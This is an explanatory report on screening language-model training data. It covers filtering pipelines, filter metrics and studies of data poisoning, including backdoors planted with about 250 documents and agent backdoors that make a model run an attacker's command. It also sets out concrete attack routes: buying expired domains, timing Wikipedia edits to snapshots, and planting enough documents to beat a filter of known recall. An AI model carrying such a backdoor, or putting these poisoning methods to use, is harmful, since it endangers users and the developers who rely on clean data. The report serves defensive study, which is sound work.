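# Screening the training data of language models for sensitive and malicious content

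## What screening is and which risks it addresses

Screening means searching a language model's training text before use and removing, masking or rewriting whatever the developers judge unsafe. A language model is a program that predicts text, and it gets most of its abilities from the text its developers train it on. This text, called the corpus, can contain material that later makes the model a security risk, including home addresses, passwords, weapons knowledge, abusive or illegal content, and passages that somebody planted to change the model's behaviour. Before training, this material is still text in files, so developers can delete what they find.

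### Where the training text comes from

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers split the corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that this is so useful because almost any task can be written as a text to continue. For example, a model that correctly continues an English sentence followed by "translated to French is" has translated the sentence.

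Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune it on worked examples, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some test. Pretraining is the much larger phase. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model spent about 47 days in pretraining, including two short extra stages on selected text, and about nine in post-training. Both phases need clean data, but the pretraining corpus is far larger, and strangers wrote most of it.

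Much of the training data of language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied since 2007. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single month's crawl contained 2.14 billion pages, with 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Commercial developers also use the archive. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists it among the sources of a text corpus of more than ten trillion tokens, alongside OpenAI's own crawling, data from partners, synthetic text and, subject to privacy settings, the conversations of individual ChatGPT users.

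Nobody reads a large training corpus in full. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of about three trillion tokens and states that full inspection is impossible. The corpus contains 2.3 trillion words, which would take one person about 17,600 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus more than ten times as large.

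Developers therefore screen with software, and the cost of computing limits which methods they can use. Soldaini and colleagues estimate that one large machine could apply simple rules to their 200 terabytes of raw text in five days. A model-based detector of personal data was impractical at that scale, so they used hand-written search patterns, which were faster but less accurate. Penedo and colleagues ran a small classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, over 15 trillion tokens. This took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, or roughly $12,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Having a large, capable model read every document would cost far more.

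### Poisoning, leakage and dangerous knowledge

Data poisoning is the placing of material in training data to change how a model behaves. It is possible because anyone can publish a web page, and the page may end up in a corpus. For example, the seller of a worthless migraine pill might publish a few hundred pages praising it, hoping that assistants later trained on web data will recommend it. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built one in an experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Planting 250 documents was enough to make the trained models produce gibberish when a set phrase appeared in the prompt, while they otherwise wrote normally.

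Private information can leak from a model even when the person who wrote the original text meant no harm. For example, a woman might post her CV on a personal site, with her address and mobile number, and take the page down once she finds a job. If a crawler has already copied the page into a training corpus, an assistant could give her number to a stranger who asks about her years later. This can happen because models memorise some passages word for word, above all those repeated in the corpus, although training mostly leaves them with general patterns. Soldaini and colleagues note that traces of personal data are abundant in large corpora and that earlier researchers had already got language models to reproduce them. Passwords and access keys that programmers leave in public code can leak in the same way.

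A third reason to screen is to keep dangerous or illegal material out of the model. A model trained on detailed weapons literature may help someone apply that knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on what remained. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. BlueDot Impact, which publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that such filtering remains difficult because the same facts about viruses can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and a model might piece together a dangerous procedure from harmless papers.

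These targets have little in common as text. Phone numbers follow a recognisable format, so a pattern search can find them. A classifier can learn to recognise weapons knowledge by its topic. Poisoned text may have neither a recognisable format nor a telltale topic, because the attacker decides what it looks like and can study the known filters first. Anthropic sees one advantage for the defender, which is that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model.

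### The order of the steps

Developers usually add screening to the curation pipeline, the fixed sequence of steps that turns raw web pages into a corpus, rather than building a separate system. The steps typically run in the following order, with counts from Olmo 3's web data.

1. Choose the sources. OpenAI (2025), for instance, describes leaving out access-restricted sites, sites that mainly collect personal data, and sites known for spam or illegal content.
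2. Extract the text. A web page arrives as code full of menus and advertisements, and an extraction tool keeps the main text.
3. Apply quality rules. These check the language, the length, the share of symbols, the amount of repetition. In Olmo 3 they cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.
4. Deduplicate, that is, remove repeated or nearly repeated text. This left Olmo 3 with 9.7 billion documents.
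5. Detect sensitive items, such as email addresses, identity numbers and access keys.
6. Classify harmful content. For illegal material OpenAI's summary mentions keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

Quality rules and deduplication are mainly meant to improve model performance, and any security benefit is a by-product. They also make the later steps practical to run. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, a detector that runs after deduplication examines one twenty-sixth as many documents.

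Some teams depart from this conventional order. Penedo and colleagues apply a second batch of quality rules after deduplication and mask email and IP addresses at the end. The pipelines in *K2-V2* (2025) and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) remove personal data before global deduplication. Soldaini and colleagues remove repeated pages early to save work, and repeated paragraphs last because cutting paragraphs out of a document can disrupt the analysis of its content.

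When a filter flags text in a document, developers can drop the whole document, mask the offending span, or rewrite the text. Soldaini and colleagues used both dropping and masking for Dolma. They replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders on web pages that held five or fewer of them, which affected 0.02% of documents, and dropped pages that held more, which affected 0.001%. They also dropped any code file in which a scanner found a password or key.

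Rewriting is the newest of these options and requires the most computation. In the pipeline of *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a Korean-centred model, one language-model pass finds the sentences that contain personal data and a second replaces the details with safe, generic ones while keeping the meaning. By the project's own measure, residual personal data fell from 89.28% to 0.13%. The argument for the extra computation is that plain masking often damages fluency and misses details that identify a person only in context. Soldaini and colleagues saw no effect on performance whether they masked or deleted, but they searched for three easily recognised kinds of item in a tiny share of documents, so their result is weak evidence against the Korean one.

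### Why removal after training is harder

A document can't simply be deleted from a trained model, because what the model learned from it is spread over billions of numerical weights and mixed with what it learned from every other document. Retraining from scratch on a cleaned corpus would solve the problem, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, calls that computationally infeasible in most cases. Ettinger and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, at a cost of $2.75 million. Developers can split the data into shards before training, so that a later deletion means retraining only one part, but this doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

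The cheaper option is unlearning, in which developers fine-tune the finished model on the material they want removed, pushing its predictions away from that text while trying to leave everything else intact. The removal tends not to last. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to a continuing series of studies showing that current methods are fragile, and itself examines relearning, in which further training brings the removed material back. Developers cannot prevent this further training on open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. *DETER* (2026) notes that an adversary can fine-tune such a model directly on the suppressed subject.

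Filtering before pretraining gives more durable protection. A team that included University of Oxford researchers removed biothreat-related text from a corpus, then tried to teach the finished model the missing subject (University of Oxford, 2025). The model resisted 10,000 steps of training on more than 300 million tokens, which the university describes as over ten times more effective than earlier methods. In *DETER*'s experiments, combining filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with filtering alone.

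Developers cannot use unlearning to remove a backdoor planted by poisoned data if they do not know it exists. Post-training may remove some planted behaviour, and Anthropic lists surviving post-training among the challenges attackers face, but developers cannot count on it to remove a backdoor.

### How to measure a filter

Recall is the share of unwanted items that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unwanted. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated on one kind of item, but precision also depends on how common unwanted items are in the corpus.

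Most classifiers give each text a score, and developers choose the threshold above which they remove it. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Soldaini and colleagues tried two thresholds for their filters for hateful and sexual text, a permissive one that removed 5.5–7.3% of the content and a strict one that removed 29.1–34.9%. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on tests, but the team chose the permissive threshold because the strict one would have left the dataset below its target size.

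Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. At 50 it was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Corpus builders use the measure to sort web pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, and Anthropic used it on its poisoned models' output, to tell gibberish from normal prose. Low perplexity means only that a text is predictable. A fluent lie can score very well.

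### 250 documents in a billion

As an illustration, if a corpus of one billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 248 of them but also wrongly flag about 10 million clean documents.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and discarded | 247 or 248 | about 10 million |
| Passed on to training | 2 or 3 | about 990 million |

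Precision here is about 0.0025%, which means that roughly 40,000 clean documents are flagged for removal for every poisoned one. Checking all the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about 83 working years. The false-positive rate would have to drop to about one in four million for even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

The volume of ten million lost documents is bearable, since Olmo 3's quality rules removed 84.6% of the web pages they processed. The trouble is that the lost 1% is concentrated in documents that resemble the filter's target. A weapons filter discards legitimate virology, and a filter for leaked passwords discards lessons on computer security. If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, applying it only to the flagged documents would cut the clean losses to about 100,000, but it would let about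 five poisoned documents through instead of two or three. However, two filters that look for similar signs do not make independent mistakes.

The rarity of bad documents also makes the 99% recall hard to verify. Developers need a set of known bad documents to measure recall, but a random sample of a million documents from this corpus would most likely contain none. They therefore have to plant test items, and they can expect the measured recall to hold only for poison that resembles those items.

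Two or three surviving documents are far fewer than the 250 that worked in Anthropic's experiment, so on these numbers the filter would probably have stopped the attack. But an attacker who expects 99% recall can plant 25,000 documents so that about 250 get through, and the filter will catch less than 99% of the documents from an attacker who has tested drafts on a copy of it.

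## How few poisoned documents are enough

How good a filter has to be depends on how much poison an attack needs. Recent experiments suggest that for some backdoors a few hundred documents can be enough, and that the number of documents matters much more than their percentage of the corpus. Researchers used to state the amount as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe. For example, 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus is ten billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant.

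### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models to find out how many documents an attacker needs. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, a set phrase made the models output nonsense. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

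The team measured the backdoor by giving each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase and comparing the perplexity of its output. They counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Anthropic's graphs show that the backdoor appeared once a model had trained on roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text barely changed that number.

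Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training a half-finished 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned texts the model had read, but the model needed more of them when they were packed closely together. A model updates its weights after each batch of texts, and the researchers suspect that the number of updates containing poison matters. With batches made entirely of poison, the attack took about four batches, or some 4,100 texts. The figure of 250 therefore depends on the backdoor and on how the poison is spread across batches.

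The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases the German backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for β gives

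β = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9)

where s is the success rate the attacker wants. The double logarithm grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number of poisoned ones by only about five, whatever the value of s. The authors warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is a description of their runs and a poor guide to much larger ones.

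They also acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether the nonsense backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a small test on the German backdoor, fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English cut the attack success rate to almost zero. This is encouraging for defenders, but the training targeted the behaviour the poison had planted, which a developer would not normally know.

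### Poison that survives post-training

There was already evidence that some pretraining poison persists through post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, for *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

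The researchers tried four attacks, each on separate models. Three used a trigger to make the model write nonsense, repeat its private instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and biased the model towards a chosen product or a false fact. All had a measurable effect after post-training except the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Safety training seems to have overwritten that backdoor, although the trigger often still made the model incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models, trained for only 5% of a full run, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

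The nonsense attack was the most potent, so Zhang and colleagues used it to test how little poison is enough. It clearly survived at 0.001% of the corpus, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. This agrees quite well with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed with about 168,000 tokens of poison and worked with 420,000. But Zhang and colleagues used the same corpus size throughout, so their results can't show whether an attack's success depends on the amount of poison or on its share of the corpus.

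An agent that runs commands on a user's computer can do much more damage than a chatbot that writes nonsense. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a backdoor in such an agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then gave them clean post-training that included reinforcement learning. A successfully poisoned agent would respond to the trigger by issuing a command that let the attacker run programs on the user's machine.

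The team compared ordinary trigger text that could turn up in a user's own request with a rare trigger string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. They ran the agent 32 times on each test request and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

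| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare one. Allowing 32 attempts is a fair test of a widely used agent, because an attacker may need only one success among many users, but it overstates how reliable the attack would be against one person making one request.

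This backdoor persisted through clean post-training and became easier to see. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss much of the danger. General capability benchmarks would not reveal the backdoor either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%.

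Hu and colleagues also tried fewer poisoned documents, using the rare-string trigger and the largest model. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the attack still succeeded within 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests (about 14 in 1,000), and the command never appeared on the same requests without the trigger. This was a single training run. A run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, which they attribute to noise. So a few thousand documents can make this backdoor work occasionally, but Hu and colleagues did not get it to work reliably with so few.

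### Does the number matter, or the share?

A larger corpus protects against poisoning only if an attack's success depends on the share of documents that are poisoned rather than the number. In that case, the attacker must add more poisoned documents as the amount of clean data grows. The 0.1% dose in the agent study was about 100 million tokens, while the same share of a ten-trillion-token corpus would be ten billion.

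The experiments differ in several ways that affect the answer.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Clean post-training afterwards | Poison and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Nonsense | Set phrase | None | 250 documents worked, 100 failed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nonsense | Set phrase | Examples and preferences | 1 million tokens worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command | Rare string | Examples, preferences and reinforcement learning | 2,500 documents gave 1.4%; about 500,000 gave 10.5% |
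| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command | Ordinary text | Examples, preferences and reinforcement learning | About 500,000 documents gave 92.7% |

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow comes from Souly and colleagues, but it is narrower than their headline suggests. Their larger models read more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could cancel out by coincidence. Ruling this out requires varying the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. They did this over a fourfold range in pretraining and a hundredfold range in fine-tuning, and found little or no dilution. However, their largest corpus was only about one-fortieth the size of a ten-trillion-token one.

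*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents call software tools covertly, also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, which varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Runs commonly installed it from about 1,000 examples. This threshold is at least ten times the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo's German backdoor, although *SilentCall* also set a stricter standard for success (90%).

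The agent experiments don't fit either account well. Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents in three corpora of different sizes, each matched to a model of a different size, and used the rare-string trigger.

| Model size | Corpus (tokens) | Share poisoned | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

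The three success rates should be similar if only the number of poisoned documents matters, and should fall from the first row to the last if only their share of the training data matters. Model size also changes between rows and could also affect the rates. Each row is a single run, so chance may explain much of the pattern. At the 0.1% dose, for instance, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

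Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs covering all three model sizes, and the attack never succeeded. This is compatible with the finding that 250 documents were enough to make models produce nonsense, because they tested a harder behaviour, post-trained the models after poisoning, and used documents of about 200 tokens each rather than 1,680. In tokens, 2,500 of the short documents are roughly equal to 250 of the longer ones. Because documents vary so much in length, studies that report only the number of documents or only the number of tokens are hard to compare.

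Theory partly explains why dilution protects so little. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. An attacker mislabels a fraction π of one class and marks those points with a trigger. If the neuron works with fixed features of the data, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to π^(−1/2). If it can learn new features, as modern networks do, one of them becomes a detector for the trigger, and the strength needed grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the share of poison a hundredfold then requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times for fixed features. Because the strength needed still depends on the share of poison, the result does not imply that a constant number of documents is enough. The neuron analysed is also far simpler than a language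 model.

For some other harms, the share clearly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was approximately Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. Models also memorise a text less well when it makes up a smaller share of the training data. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, those trained on the smaller corpus were better at memorising a password that appeared once. Fine-tuning can also remove more of the effect of some poison from larger models, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found for planted comments that favour a product or other named subject.

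A plausible reason for the contrast is that a backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean text. More clean text therefore does little to train away the planted response, whereas it directly improves general prediction. On the present evidence, developers should treat the number of poisoned documents as decisive for simple backdoors, and treat the question as open for complicated ones. Wrongly assuming that a large corpus will dilute the poison is riskier than the opposite mistake, because it would lead developers to accept a filter that is too weak.

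### The recall a filter needs

Suppose an attacker plants N poisoned documents and a filter has recall r. On average, (1 − r)N documents survive. To keep that average below 100, the filter needs

r > 1 − 100/N

| Documents planted | Recall needed | Most the filter can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 90% | fewer than 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | above 99% | fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

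If an attacker plants ten times as many documents, the filter must miss a tenth of the share it missed before to keep the number that get through the same. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall. A language model can write 100,000 documents cheaply, so writing them is unlikely to stop an attacker. Getting them into the corpus is harder, and Anthropic argues that this limited attackers more than the number of documents did.

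An imperfect filter still forces the attacker to plant more documents. If the filter has recall r, the attacker has to plant T/(1 − r) documents for T to survive. At 99% recall, an attack that needs 250 surviving documents requires planting 25,000, while one that needs 50,000 requires planting five million. Filtering is therefore a better defence against complicated backdoors than against simple ones, if complicated backdoors need more poisoned documents.

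The threshold of 100 is only an illustration. It is based on one kind of backdoor, which 100 documents failed to plant in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a different backdoor might need fewer. Fewer than 100 examples were enough to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although that was in fine-tuning. Document length also matters. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one page into the corpus can make the page longer, so even a single document that gets past screening might contain a lot of poisoned text. But 100 may be stricter than necessary for the agent backdoor, which 250 short documents failed to plant.

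The formula also gives only an average. If a filter with 90% recall missed each of 1,000 documents independently, more than 100 would survive about half the time. Raising recall to 92% would make that unlikely. But documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none. For example, a filter tested on 100 styles of poison might catch everything in 99 styles and nothing in the other. Its measured recall would be 99%, but it would miss all 10,000 documents planted by an attacker who used that style.

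## Choosing sources and checking that data has not been altered

Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary prose, so a content filter has no fixed template to search for. But developers can also judge text by its source, whatever its wording. They decide which sources to trust, then check that the files they receive match what those sources published.

For years, hardly anyone checked whether training data had been altered. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could exploit this in ten image datasets and in Wikipedia, and what it would cost.

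### Expired domains

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original sites, often years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put any image at its old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

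By buying expired domains that hosted images, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M for $60 a year. Both datasets contain hundreds of millions of captioned images. Older datasets are more exposed. About 6.5% of the images in a 2010 collection of celebrity faces were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

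To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only images whose domains would have cost less than $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made an image-recognition model give the target picture the wrong label they had chosen in 60% of cases. The researchers searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

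Text corpora are less exposed to this attack because developers usually download them as finished files, which the buyer of an expired domain can't change. But a developer who recrawls a list of trusted sites each year has the same problem as the image datasets.

### What a hash proves

The defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, changing one letter of the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number.

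When the maintainer collects an item x, they compute its hash h = H(x) and publish h beside the address. Someone who later downloads x′ from that address applies a simple rule:

keep x′ only if H(x′) = h

An attacker who buys the domain in the meantime can change the image, but the changed image will fail the check.

A matching hash proves only that an item has not changed since the maintainer hashed it. If a page already contained poisoned content when the crawler visited, its hash will still match. A user of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, described what may be a similar case in a thread called *fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*. The user found posts in the network's downloadable archives that did not appear in a search of its public database, including one dated 2025 that gave advice about a 2027 version of a database program. If this single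 report is right, a hash of the archive would not have exposed the invented posts, because they were in the file from the start.

Checking hashes also rejects a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed harmlessly, since websites often resize and re-compress their images. The check therefore catches all later tampering, but has a false-positive rate of roughly 62% among the images still online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to fool it.

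After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the program that made about three quarters of the downloads they had logged. They suggest that many users will leave this option off because they care more about accuracy than security. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

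Developers can also use hashes to find files already known to be bad. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of these datasets, used lists of link and image hashes from child-protection organisations to remove links to suspected abuse material from its five-billion-image dataset. According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, it removed 2,236 links, and people who had built smaller datasets from the old version can compare the two versions and delete the same entries. However, LAION says in *Questions, answered* that it cannot act on past releases that circulate by torrent. It now asks for contact details before giving access to at least one part of the cleaned dataset, which could help it warn users if another problem turns up.

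### Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on snapshots that it publishes regularly. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when it was copied. An attacker who knows when a page will be copied can edit it just before.

When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied into a snapshot. Snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Wikipedia published the start time. The copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in the same order at almost the same pace each time, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot would be copied about five hours into the next. About 32% of the edits that volunteers later undid had stayed up for more than an hour.

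Combining these figures, the researchers estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would have ended up in the snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into the snapshot, the number of documents that planted the nonsense backdoor described earlier. That many edits would probably attract attention, though a patient attacker could spread them over many snapshots.

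Carlini and colleagues propose two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker has to keep the edit up for the whole snapshot. If volunteers take Δ hours to undo vandalism and the snapshot lasts T hours, the share of articles protected is

1 − Δ/T

This is about 90% for a 24-hour snapshot, given that volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to remove an edit. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit afterwards.

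The other defence is to copy the articles, wait, apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. Wikipedia would have to ignore corrections from anyone else, because an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. A five-minute wait would catch 50% of malicious edits, and a one-day wait would catch 90%. Neither defence does much against a subtle edit to an article that few people read. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a change to the snapshots.

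### Which websites to trust

Common Crawl has no moderators, and there is no trusted original to compare its pages with, so developers who use it have to decide which websites they trust.

A block-list excludes domains known to be bad. The standard rules used for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus, include one. A block-list could cover the public addresses where poisoning tools serve text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces some of these addresses into Common Crawl. But a block-list can't cover domains that attackers have only recently registered.

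An allow-list admits only approved domains, so it keeps out new and unknown ones by default. But a domain can get a new owner after it is approved. When Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks, they checked registration records for changes of ownership. A developer could do the same before each crawl and drop any domain sold since its approval. Even a site with an honest owner may contain text by strangers, such as comments.

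*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. If a developer kept one in ten of these pages at random, an attacker would have to plant ten times as many documents there to get the same number into the corpus. This is equivalent to a filter with 90% recall that also discards 90% of the harmless pages of that kind. That is a large loss, but the method doesn't depend on detecting the poison, so an attacker can't get around it by changing the wording.

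*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also suggests comparing each page with earlier crawls and flagging it if new text from users has appeared. Carlini and colleagues are more doubtful about comparing versions, because an ordinary web page can change by any amount between visits. Looking only at text from users avoids part of this objection, but the check would still flag busy forums constantly. About a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive also have no earlier version to compare. Nobody has yet tested either of the paper's proposals against real or simulated poison.

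Carlini and colleagues also mention trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites at once. This might work for a short factual claim or an image caption, but most honest writing appears in only one place, so applying the rule to whole documents would remove most of the corpus.

### Signatures and records of origin

A hash is only as trustworthy as the place it comes from. If a dataset and its hashes are stored on the same server, an attacker who breaks in can replace both, and the check will pass. A digital signature solves this. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key approved this exact file.

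A signature doesn't show that a file is safe, or that the right person had the key. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a software attack from June 2026 in which the attackers hijacked a publisher's credentials and used them to release malicious versions of 32 packages. These versions carried the signatures that are supposed to confirm a package's origin. Attackers could release a malicious signed dataset in the same way.

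A dishonest or hacked maintainer could also give one customer a different dataset from everyone else. To prevent this, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash, modelled on the logs already used for website security certificates. Customers could then check that they all received the same version, and anyone could see later changes.

Records of origin are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. For example, a developer might learn that a cooking site had been selling space for planted text since March. If the corpus has an address, a crawl date and a hash for each document, the developer can find every page taken from the site since then and work out which models were trained on them. Without those records, they would have to search for the planted text itself, and they may not know what it looks like.

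### Datasets and models from public hubs

For post-training, developers often download datasets and models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload them. Microsoft researchers warn in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's programs.

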